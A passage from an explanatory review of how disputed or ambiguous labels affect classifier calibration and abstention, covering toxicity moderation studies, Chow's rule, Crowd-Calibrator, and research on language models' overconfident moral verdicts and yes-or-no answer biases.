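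A refusal can also help a classifier find its boundary. If annotators mostly decline comments that are close to the line between offensive and harmless, then each refusal is evidence that the line runs nearby. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, work out how much can be learned this way. If r is the probability that the annotator answers, the information in the refusal or response is proportional to

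r(1 − r).

This is 0.25 when the annotator answers half the time, about 0.05 when they answer 95 percent of the time, and zero when they always answer. The refusals must also depend on where the classifier's boundary lies. If people decline only because they are tired, their refusals can't be used to locate it.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan tested a method that uses this information to choose which consumer complaints to have labeled. The refusals came from real people. At the two largest labeling budgets, the method made fewer errors than one that treated a refusal only as a lost label. At the smallest budget, choosing the complaints whose predicted labels were least certain worked better. The researchers replaced every returned label with the correct one, so the test doesn't show what happens when annotators also make mistakes. They also measured errors rather than calibration.

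### What dropping disputed items does

Builders often discard disputed items because their labels seem unreliable. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it exaggerates how much people agree. Imagine a large number of similar comments that 60 percent of people find offensive, with five annotators for each. If the builder keeps only unanimous comments, the chance that all five say "offensive" is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent, and the chance that all five say "not offensive" is 0.4⁵, or 1.0 percent. More than nine in ten of these comments disappear. Among those that remain, the share labeled "offensive" is

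7.8 / (7.8 + 1.0) = 88%.

A classifier trained on these labels would give such comments an 88 percent probability of being offensive. Training on majority labels from the same panels would lower that to 68 percent, and training on the annotators' separate answers would lower it to 60 percent. Filtering for agreement can therefore inflate confidence more than majority voting does. It also removes most of the examples that could have taught the classifier to be less confident on ambiguous comments. If the filter removed every comment of this kind, the data would not determine the classifier's confidence on them, which would depend on how the network happened to interpolate between the clear cases.

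Forcing labels on ambiguous posts may do little practical harm. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained one hate-speech classifier only on posts with unanimous labels and another on majority labels for all posts. They then let each classifier abstain when its confidence was low. Both could answer about 69 percent of the test posts with 90 percent accuracy. At 95 percent accuracy, the classifier trained on unanimous posts could answer 44 percent and the one trained on majority labels could answer 48 percent.

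### Chow's rule

A model that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the usual setup, in which a classifier can answer yes, no or "don't know", and "don't know" costs less than a mistake. Suppose that a mistake costs 1, an abstention costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If the probability that the answer is right is p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer only when

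1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c.

This is called Chow's rule, after Chi-Keung Chow, who studied automatic character recognition in the 1950s. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its top answer is never below 0.5, so a model that follows the rule never abstains if the penalty is above 0.5.

The rule assumes that the model's confidence equals its chance of being right. On ambiguous items, that chance depends on the standard used to score the answer. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a comment offensive, and the model is scored against a randomly chosen annotator. An overconfident model with a confidence of 0.93 answers and is wrong 40 percent of the time, for an average penalty of 0.4. A model with a confidence of 0.60 abstains and receives half that penalty, 0.2.

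If a panel of 51 people makes the final decision, the confident model does better. The panel says "offensive" 93 percent of the time, so the confident model loses an average of only 0.07 by answering, while the cautious one still loses 0.2 by abstaining. Training on the panel's majority labels is then the right way to prepare a model that can abstain. This training does harm when the system's designers want the model to defer on comments that divide people, because it trains the model to predict the majority verdict instead.

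### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers describe an abstaining model with two figures. Coverage is the share of items the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. The average cost per item is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × c.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments. Everybody agrees about 700 of them, and opinion on the other 300 is divided 60 to 40. Two models always choose the more common answer and have a confidence of 0.99 on the clear comments, but they differ on the disputed ones. The table scores them against a random annotator, with a cost of 0.2 for abstaining:

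| Confidence on disputed comments | Cutoff | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.80 | 100% | 12% | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 70% | 0% | 0.06 |
| 0.93 | 0.95 | 70% | 0% | 0.06 |

Raising the cutoff to 0.95 completely repairs the overconfident model, because its confidence was still lower on disputed comments than on clear ones. A team that has annotators' separate answers can find this cutoff by testing several, but if it instead takes the cutoff from Chow's rule and trusts the model's probabilities, the model will answer too often. Measures that summarize error rates over all cutoffs depend only on how the model ranks the items, so they can't detect this kind of overconfidence.

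A confidence cutoff doesn't help if the model's confidence is a poor guide to which items are disputed. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained language models on majority labels for emotions, film reviews and hate speech, then compared the entropy of the models' probabilities with the entropy of the annotators' answers. On emotions, the correlation for one model was only 0.10. Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained copies raised it to 0.23. Training on soft labels gave average correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 across the datasets. Panels of only about three to six annotators limit how high these correlations can go, but abstaining on low confidence would clearly miss many of the disputed items.

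### Crowd-Calibrator

Khurana and colleagues hoped that soft labels would lower a model's confidence on disputed posts enough for confidence to be used to decide when it should abstain. They trained RoBERTa-large on about 42,000 posts labeled for hate speech, with up to five annotators per post, using either majority labels or soft labels. Soft labels gave slightly better calibration and a slightly closer match to the annotators. But the two versions had similar confidence distributions overall, and both were often highly confident on posts that divided the annotators. The soft-label version gave more of its answers with lower confidence, especially when it was wrong about a post on which annotators agreed.

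This result is evidence against the simple view that majority labels cause overconfidence and soft labels cure it. One possible reason for the result is that the researchers made the soft labels by applying softmax to the votes instead of using vote shares. Applied to raw vote counts, softmax turns both a two-to-one vote and a single annotator's one-to-zero vote into 73 and 27 percent, so a post that divided its annotators would get the same target as a post that only one person had seen. The two versions also used different loss functions, so the labels weren't the only difference between them.

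The researchers then built Crowd-Calibrator, which compares the model's probabilities with a prediction of how people would answer. For hate speech, they trained a small program for each of 24 annotators who had labeled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the programs' outputs into one prediction. For sentence inference, they trained one program directly on ChaosNLI's 100 answers per sentence pair. The model abstains if its probabilities are too far from the prediction.

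Distance alone doesn't make the model abstain when it matches an uncertain crowd. If the model and the predicted crowd both split 60–40 on a post, the distance between them is zero, and the model would answer a question that divides people. The researchers therefore added the entropy of the model's probabilities to the distance, which helped in most of the original tests.

The table gives the share of items each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy against the recorded labels. The Crowd-Calibrator rows show one of the best-performing versions for each task:

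| Task | Method | Lower accuracy target | Higher accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (90%, 95%) | Confidence, majority labels | 69% | 48% |
| Hate speech (90%, 95%) | Confidence, soft labels | 68% | 32% |
| Hate speech (90%, 95%) | Crowd-Calibrator | 70% | 46% |
| Sentence inference (80%, 90%) | Confidence, majority labels | 62% | 8% |
| Sentence inference (80%, 90%) | Crowd-Calibrator | 76% | 36% |

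On hate speech, plain confidence from the model trained on majority labels did about as well as the more complex method, and soft labels did clearly worse at the higher target. Pavlovic and colleagues cite findings that label smoothing can also make abstention less effective, because it fails to lower confidence on items the model has learned badly. They suspect that human soft labels behave better, but their evidence is a few example images.

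Crowd-Calibrator's advantage on sentence inference is large, though the test had only 312 pairs. Some of the advantage probably comes from extra data, since the plain model never saw the 100 answers per pair. Crowd-Calibrator also did better on three hate-speech datasets from other sources. For each of these, the researchers reported results for the group of annotators that worked best, so the method looks somewhat better than it would if they had chosen the group in advance.

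### Disputed comments and costly mistakes

A site shouldn't necessarily send a comment to a moderator just because people disagree about it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) examined this using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. The main model was a cheap commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav calls it System One to hide its identity.

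System One was badly overconfident when judged against the answers of a randomly chosen rater. On a random sample of ordinary comments, when it gave a 97 percent probability of "toxic", only about 49 percent of raters agreed. Its average calibration error on that sample was 33 points. Refitting its probabilities to the raters' answers reduced the error to 13 points.

The model's confidence also failed to identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. The AUROC, here the chance that a comment from that quarter gets lower confidence than one of the others, was 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yadav also asked the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and averaged its uncertainty across the six answers. This average had an AUROC of 0.75, but only 0.52 on hate speech from another platform.

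The results were different for decisions. Yadav assumed that leaving a comment up costs 5 times the share of raters who call it toxic, that removing it costs the share who don't, and that sending it to a person costs 0.5:

| Raters who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
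| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Having a person review a comment is worth the time only when between 10 and 50 percent of raters call the comment toxic, and the net benefit is largest at about 17 percent. When raters are evenly divided, review is no better than removing the comment, once the reviewer's time is counted.

With these costs, System One's confidence was a better guide to which comments to send than the uncertainty of the six answers. On a score that summarizes the cost over all possible workloads (lower is better), confidence scored 0.504, the six answers 0.542 and random choice 0.546. The best possible score was 0.417. Confidence did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of costs that Yadav tried, and did worse only where leaving up a toxic comment cost twice as much as removing a harmless one.

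Yadav traces most of this advantage to a coincidence. When System One gave a comment a 50 percent probability of being toxic, only about 24 percent of raters called it toxic. So the comments it seemed least sure about were close to the 17 percent point, where a person's judgment reduces expected loss the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, sending people the comments closest to 50 percent was slightly worse than choosing at random. A site with calibrated probabilities should instead calculate the expected loss from the better automatic action for each comment, and send people the comments where that loss is highest.

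The audit can't show whether forced labels made System One overconfident, because it doesn't examine the model's training. One of its comparisons suggests that majority labels don't necessarily hide disagreement. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was trained on majority labels for other comments in the dataset. It detected disputed comments with an AUROC of 0.70, perhaps because similar comments had conflicting labels.

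Yadav also compared System One with 14 larger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and 13 of them. The comparison used only 56 comments, so it could have missed substantial differences.

### Sending disputed posts to people

A site that does want people to review contested posts needs a way to find them. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had five copies of a small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judge 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset. Each copy's instructions stressed a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each one decided whether to keep or remove the post and wrote down its reasons. The researchers then grouped the posts by whether the verdicts agreed and whether the reasons were similar:

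| Verdicts | Reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four of five agree | similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Three to two | different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Three to two | similar | 127 | 0.81 |

This grouping had an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting the quarter of posts that divided people most, compared with 0.66 for the split in the verdicts alone and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. Using the reasons also leaves fewer posts to review. The verdicts split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 posts, too many for most sites, but only 127 of those had similar reasons.

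Wawer and Chudziak suggest that similar reasons with opposite verdicts may indicate a conflict of values. The table only partly fits this. Posts on which the copies agreed for similar reasons should have been the easiest, yet they divided people more than posts on which the copies agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance. The method's advantage also disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so it depends on varying them. The study involved no moderators, and the researchers didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary. They also used annotators' disagreement as the target, and some of that disagreement comes from mistakes and missing context.

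Even after a post reaches a person, the model's guess can influence the outcome. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found in a user study that suggested labels on ambiguous items carried a high risk of swaying people without their noticing, even towards wrong answers. A moderator who sees "97 percent toxic" beside a contested comment may therefore not judge it independently. If the site later trains on such decisions, its data could show more agreement than people would have reached on their own.

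### Abstention across identity groups

An abstaining model can also work well on average but poorly on particular subjects. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 others. With ordinary training, it misclassified 5.35 percent of the test comments. When it abstained on the 30 percent it was least sure about, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.75 percent. It made about 105 mistakes on 14,000 comments instead of 1,070 on 20,000, but left 6,000 comments for someone else to judge.

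Abstaining helped much less on comments that mention white people. Surana reports that the error rate on these comments stayed at 14 percent or more however often the model abstained, although the published gaps between groups imply a rate closer to 12 percent at this level of abstention. The model was confident in many of its wrong answers, so a confidence cutoff did not remove them. For example, it gave the harmless remark "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91 percent probability of being toxic. The test set had only 276 comments in this group.

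Calibration showed a similar pattern, with an error of 1.3 points overall but 3.9 to 14.4 points for comments that mention particular groups. Small samples explain part of this difference. The largest error was for the 83 comments that mention Jewish people, which were divided among 15 confidence bins. If they were spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model with 90 percent accuracy would still show gaps of about 10 points by chance. The real effect is smaller because most comments fall into a few bins, but it still inflates the error for small groups while hardly affecting the overall error.

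Surana also tried two training methods meant to treat groups more equally. One gave more weight to comments about rarely mentioned groups. The other, called Group DRO, kept raising the weight of whichever group had the highest loss. Both ranked harmless comments about these groups more fairly, but gave more than 3 percent of harmless comments about white people a toxicity probability above 99 percent, which ordinary training never did. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated which answers were right.

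In all of these error rates, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, so a model is marked wrong for flagging a comment that 45 percent of raters called toxic. If comments about race divide raters more than other comments do, some of the errors that remain after abstention reflect disagreement among raters. Surana could have checked this, because Civil Comments records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, but the study converted those shares to yes-or-no labels before training and testing.

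## Moral judgment: dilemmas, indecision and yes-or-no verdicts

A driver hits a deer on a forest road and badly injures it. The driver can kill the deer to end its pain or drive away. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) quotes this scenario from MoralChoice, a set of moral questions for language models. Suppose that 70 of 100 people would kill the deer. A dataset builder could store the majority label or a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3, as with any disputed item. A biopsy or a sharper picture might settle other disputed labels, but not what the driver should do, so it is unclear what a model trained on the soft label would be 70 percent confident of.

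### What a moral vote share means

On the simplest reading, the label is a forecast of how another person from the same population would answer. *Scruples* (2020) took this approach with 32,766 real-life anecdotes, and 626,714 judgments of them, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The share of each judgment estimates the probability that a forum member holds that opinion. Anyone can test such a forecast by asking more people, without first settling what makes an action right. But half of the anecdotes had about eight judgments or fewer, so their forecasts are rough, and all the forecasts apply only to people like the forum's members.

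The label could also express moral uncertainty, a 70 percent probability that killing the deer is right. There is something to be said for this. A person who learns that many thoughtful people disagree has some reason to be less sure, and a system that gives moral advice should arguably show similar doubt. Even so, the vote share is the wrong number. Suppose that there is a right answer, that both answers are equally likely at the outset, and that each of the 100 people independently has the same chance of getting it right. A vote of 70 to 30 then implies these probabilities that the majority is right:

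| Chance that each person is right | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | over 99.99% |
| 51% | 83% |
| 49% | 17% |

A small change in people's reliability reverses the conclusion, and nobody can measure that reliability without already knowing the right answers. People also learn their morals from one another, so their mistakes are not independent. In a society where 70 percent of people accepted slavery, a soft label of 0.7 for "acceptable" would have predicted people's answers very well but been terrible moral guidance.

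Researchers who use majority labels on moral questions sometimes say themselves that these labels don't establish what is morally right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) treats its majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) goes further and calls correctness undefined in normative judgment. Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers can reject this further claim, but would still need an argument other than the majority vote to show what those answers are.

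A person who declines to choose may be certain that both options are wrong, or may believe that a coin toss is the fair way to decide. Recording that person as half a vote for each option neither predicts their choice nor measures their doubt. Only the prediction can be checked against data, so in the rest of this section "overconfident" means more certain than the spread of human answers justifies.

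### Why people decline to choose

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 pairs. Another 62 saw the same pairs but could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30 percent). Annotators chose "don't know" far less often in the labeling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe.

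A dataset builder might drop the coin flips, or count each one as half a vote for each patient. If either treatment captured what people meant, the result should match the answers of the group that had to choose:

| Group and treatment | Votes for the majority's patient | Votes for the other patient | Majority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Could flip, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
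| Could flip, flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither matched, and both differences were statistically significant. The test pooled the answers as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The table also suggests what undecided people do when they have to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have picked the majority's patient about 71 percent of the time:

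0.70 × 0.89 + 0.30 × 0.71 ≈ 0.83

Guessing would have given 50 percent, and people willing to choose gave 89 percent. So undecided people often had a leaning, which the forced choice counted as a full vote.

For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. When a coin flip was available, only 22 of 62 picked that patient, 5 picked the other and 35 preferred the coin. A soft label from the first group would be 90–10, even though more than half of the second group did not want to decide. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar reversal for two patients who differed only by one alcoholic drink a week, and suggest that forced choices can bias the data against people who drink slightly more than average. Keeping every vote would not have helped, because the forced answers already left out people's indecision. The 90 percent figure is still a good forecast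 of what people say when they must choose, but a poor estimate of how many of them favor that choice.

### Five explanations of indecision

Researchers who study preferences usually assume that people decline to choose when the options seem about equally good. McElfresh and colleagues compared this explanation with four others. In each model, a person assigns a value to each patient, and these values determine scores for choosing patient A, choosing patient B and flipping the coin. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities.

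Under the usual explanation, patient A's score is A's value minus B's, patient B's score is B's value minus A's, and the coin's score is a fixed number, say 0.5. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the scores are 1, −1 and 0.5, and the person chooses A 57 percent of the time, B 8 percent and the coin 35 percent. If the patients are worth the same, the coin's share rises to 45 percent. The other models differ in when the coin becomes attractive.

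In the second study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs and could flip a coin. The researchers left out 26 people who never did. They fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half:

| A person flips the coin when | People for whom this model predicted best |
|---|---|
| the patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| both patients seem highly deserving | 22 |
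| one patient seems far more deserving | 11 |
| neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A small neural network made the best predictions for 30 of the other 36 people, a standard choice model for 5, and random guessing for 1. The usual explanation therefore did best for only about a quarter of the participants.

The differences between the models were small, however. For a typical participant, the best of the five models gave the actual answers a probability of about 44 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard choice model and 33 percent for guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, some of the rankings must be due to chance. McElfresh and colleagues were also surprised by how well the third explanation did, since it is odd to hesitate when one option is clearly better. The second study is decent evidence that people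 decline for different reasons, but it can't show why any particular person declined. The first study is stronger evidence that indecision is more than a mental coin flip, because it compared what people did with and without the option to decline.

### Conflict and indifference

People can also be undecided because they care too little about either option or because they care a great deal about both. Flanigan and Si (2026) describe both kinds of indecision mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, and add up the evidence for each option separately instead of keeping only the difference between the two totals.

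If the total evidence is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference is a small fraction of it, the person is conflicted. The table shows how this works when both thresholds are 0.25, one of the settings in Flanigan and Si's simulations. The amounts of evidence are made up. The last column gives the answer probability in the standard model, which uses only the difference, d:

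1 / (1 + e^(−10d))

| Whom or what to save | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Difference | State | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifferent | 62% |
| One's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | conflicted | 62% |
| Five strangers or one | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | decided | 95% |

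The standard model cannot distinguish the bag case from the mother case. Flanigan and Si argue that a forced comparison treats a choice made under conflict or indifference as if the person endorsed it as fully as a firm judgment. Repeating the question would not always reveal the doubt, because some people settle hard cases by a fixed rule, such as always putting family first.

Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study, in which each participant talked through three choices. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 the signs appeared in at least two of the three choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so 18 out of 20 may overstate how many people were torn.

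To measure the effect of forcing a choice, the researchers simulated people with known priorities and had a program estimate those priorities from their answers. When the simulated people were undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their top priority or favored whoever was most like themselves. The error in the estimated priorities was 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. This error hardly mattered for most decisions, because the program's choices lost at most 2.6 percent of the available benefit on average. In the worst cases, the loss was between 17 and 39 percent.

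The program learned faster when the simulated people could report indecision. With thresholds of 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2 when they could. It was 0.16 when they had to choose and answered exactly as the program assumed, and 0.34 when the program dropped the undecided answers. Reporting only "I can't decide" worked about as well as distinguishing conflict from indifference. One extra button could therefore be enough for estimating priorities, though it would not show whether a person was conflicted or indifferent.

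These predictions were tested only on simulated people, whose reports of indecision largely matched the program's assumptions. Forced answers worked better when the simulated people were undecided about almost everything. The simulations measured errors in the estimated priorities, not the calibration of a model's confidence.

### Language models and the kidney question

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 models on MoralChoice, which has 687 scenarios with a clearly better option and 680 without one. Most models followed common sense on the clear scenarios and were highly uncertain on the ambiguous ones, though some had clear preferences even on those. Some models were also unsure about the clear scenarios, apparently because they failed to follow the instructions.

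In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found much less hesitation in models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models 14 kidney decisions from the earlier research, 60 times each, and compared the answers with people's. People chose against the majority 17.3 percent of the time. For the eight models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent (Llama 3.3) to 6.2 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The two studies used different dilemmas and measures, so they don't establish that models became more decisive over time. If they did, one possible cause is training on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

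A single person would also give much the same answer every time, so comparing one model with many people may seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or website would use the same model for every case, so what matters is whether its answers match the range of human judgments. That is a good reason to measure how much a model's answers vary if it is meant to represent the public. But giving the same answer 60 times doesn't show that a model is overconfident in its own view, just as it wouldn't show that about a person.

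The models also sometimes favored the less popular side, which puts a nearly certain answer even further from human opinion. On another set of questions, answered by 150 people, the models agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect. On questions that divided people, most models often preferred the patient the majority had rejected. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

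Dickerson and colleagues then let the models answer "flip a coin". People chose this option fairly evenly across the questions, but the models seldom chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed how often some models were undecided, but indecision remained rare.

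### Training a model to flip a coin

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether labels that record indecision can teach it. They took the 132 people from the second kidney survey who had been allowed to flip a coin, trained four open models on the first 30 answers from each person (3,960 in all), and tested them on the last 10. The models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often each one predicted the person's answer, which could be either patient or the coin:

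| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |

Before training, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but in over 60 percent of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also did not choose it in over 75 percent of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training made the models indecisive more often without teaching them when indecision is appropriate.

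This is the closest test so far of whether richer labels teach a model to be unsure about the right moral questions. A perfectly calibrated model could have produced similar figures, even though the result looks discouraging. Each person in the survey judged a different set of pairs, so the test compares the model with only one person's answer to each case. Suppose that in each case 30 percent of people would choose to flip a coin, which was the overall rate in the first survey, and that a model learned exactly this. If it chose the coin at random 30 percent of the time, 70 percent of its coin flips would be in cases where the person had picked a patient, and it would miss 70 percent of the person's coin flips.

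People also differ in how willing they are to flip a coin at all, and 26 never did. A model can't predict these differences without information about who is answering. A small neural network and a decision tree, each trained only on the survey data, reached 67 and 64 percent accuracy, about the same as the best language model. This suggests that some of the remaining error comes from differences between people.

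A fairer test would have many people judge each new case and compare the share who choose to flip a coin with the probability the model gives that option. The 15 pairs from the first survey, with 62 people each, could serve as a small version of this test. The study shows that a few thousand labels can make a model express indecision, but not how closely that indecision matches people's. Even the proprietary models in the study are now well behind the leading ones, and newer models might learn more from the same labels.

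### Everyday dilemmas and divided opinion

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from everyday dilemmas posted on the Reddit forum that *Scruples* had used. They had a language model rewrite posts from the second half of 2024 so that they no longer sounded like the forum, then kept only the rewritten posts that the model didn't identify as coming from it. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma.

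Each model judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The GPT models' share of "acceptable" answers differed from the human share by an average of about 25 points. Drawing the answers from a panel of ten models reduced the gap to 22 points. Models did well on dilemmas that almost everyone judged the same way, but where people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave one answer almost every time, usually "acceptable".

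Any model that always sided with the majority would show this pattern. Its gap would be 5 points if people divided 95 to 5, and 45 points if they divided 55 to 45. The GPT models' 34-point gap is therefore smaller than a completely certain model's would be, but their answers are still far from the human spread. Some of the gap is also due to chance, since two samples of 32 answers would typically differ by about 10 points even if the model and the public were both evenly divided. The gap also depends on the sampling temperature. When Russo and colleagues lowered it to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, the same panel's average gap rose from 22 to 29 points.

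Forum members can give five verdicts, but the dataset includes only two, that the writer was in the wrong and that the writer was not. It leaves out the verdicts that everyone was at fault, that nobody was, and that more information was needed, the only one that plainly expressed doubt. Russo and colleagues report that the two included verdicts made up 98.6 percent of the total, but the separate figures they give for them, 63 and 27 percent, add up to only 90.

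The dropped verdicts are also the ones that models change most often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept all five verdicts in a study of 2,939 posts from the same forum. They altered the posts, for example by removing a sentence, retelling the story in the third person or adding that friends had taken one side. Models changed their verdict 54 percent of the time when they had first judged that nobody was at fault, 51 percent when they had judged that everyone was, and only 9 percent when they had judged that the other person was. A two-verdict dataset that leaves out shared blame forces the least stable judgments into the two remaining categories.

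Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap without retraining any model. They used a program to identify the values people mentioned in their comments, such as honesty or compassion, and measured how often each value came up for each topic. Before each answer, they gave the model a few values drawn at random in those proportions and told it to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. A gap of 5 points is surprisingly low, since with 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone would typically leave about 7. However, divided dilemmas may have had more comments than average. Telling the model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't help.

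This method imitates a population split by changing the instructions, but each answer can still be completely certain. A person who asks for advice only once gets one firm verdict with no sign that others would disagree, a problem Russo and colleagues acknowledge.

A model that matched the vote share might still have judged for different reasons. On 500 short moral questions, Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models matched the majority label 88 to 89 percent of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other. But when models and annotators had to name the principles behind a judgment of everyday morality, the models' answers overlapped less with the annotators' (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the annotators' answers did with one another (0.42).

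### How the question changes the verdict

Some of the certainty in a model's moral verdicts comes from how researchers ask for them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts, 21 percent of the replies assigned no blame. When they asked the same models for one of five verdicts, that share was 0.2 percent in one format and 2 percent in another, even though "more information needed" was on the list. The 21 percent is approximate because another language model sorted the free replies into verdicts, and two people who checked a sample of those replies agreed with each other on only 66 percent of the sample.

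A yes-or-no question adds its own distortions. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action may approve, or it may tend to say "yes" or to pick whichever answer comes first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In each dilemma, one option broke a moral rule for the greater good. Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved of an option or opposed it, and whether "yes" or "no" came first.

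Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, chose the greater-good option much less often when that required answering "yes" than when it required "no". The difference was 91 percentage points when "yes" came first and 49 points when "no" came first. The effect of the word is the average of the two, 70 points, and the effect of position is half the difference between them, 21 points. With extended reasoning, the 91-point difference shrank by about 70 points.

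Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and found a third effect. Some models favored whichever answer affirmed the statement in the question, whatever its label or position. For GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, this effect was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. The ordinary test, which only reverses the question, had shown almost no bias in the same model.

These effects are largest where the model has no strong view. Huang first measured each model's view of a dilemma, θ, by asking for ratings on graded scales, with −1 for one option and +1 for the other. In the fitted formula, the question's format shifts this view by an amount m in one direction or the other, and s sets how gradually the answers change:

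probability of choosing an option = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

When m and s are both 0.2 and θ is 0.8, the model chooses the option 99 percent of the time with one format and 95 percent with the other. When θ is 0 instead, the figures are 73 and 27 percent. A firm answer to a single yes-or-no question about a close dilemma may therefore depend mostly on the wording.

Letting models answer in free text avoided much of this problem. Huang asked the models to state their decision in their own words, and two other models from different families recorded which option each chose. Those two agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored, and the decisions correlated closely with the graded ratings (median 0.87). The original models committed to one option in 97.5 percent of their replies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models withheld judgment far more often, probably because nobody had asked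 them to decide.

Huang's experiment tests how people question models. It doesn't compare models trained on yes-or-no labels with models trained on anything else, so it can't show that such labels cause overconfidence. But it is a reason to be cautious about studies that try to show this with a single question format. Russo and colleagues, for example, always listed "acceptable" before "unacceptable" in their standard instructions. The models' tendency to answer "acceptable" on dilemmas where opinion is divided could come partly from that order, or from a bias toward the affirmative answer, so changing the training labels might not remove it.

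## Language models trained on pairwise choices and pass-or-fail grades

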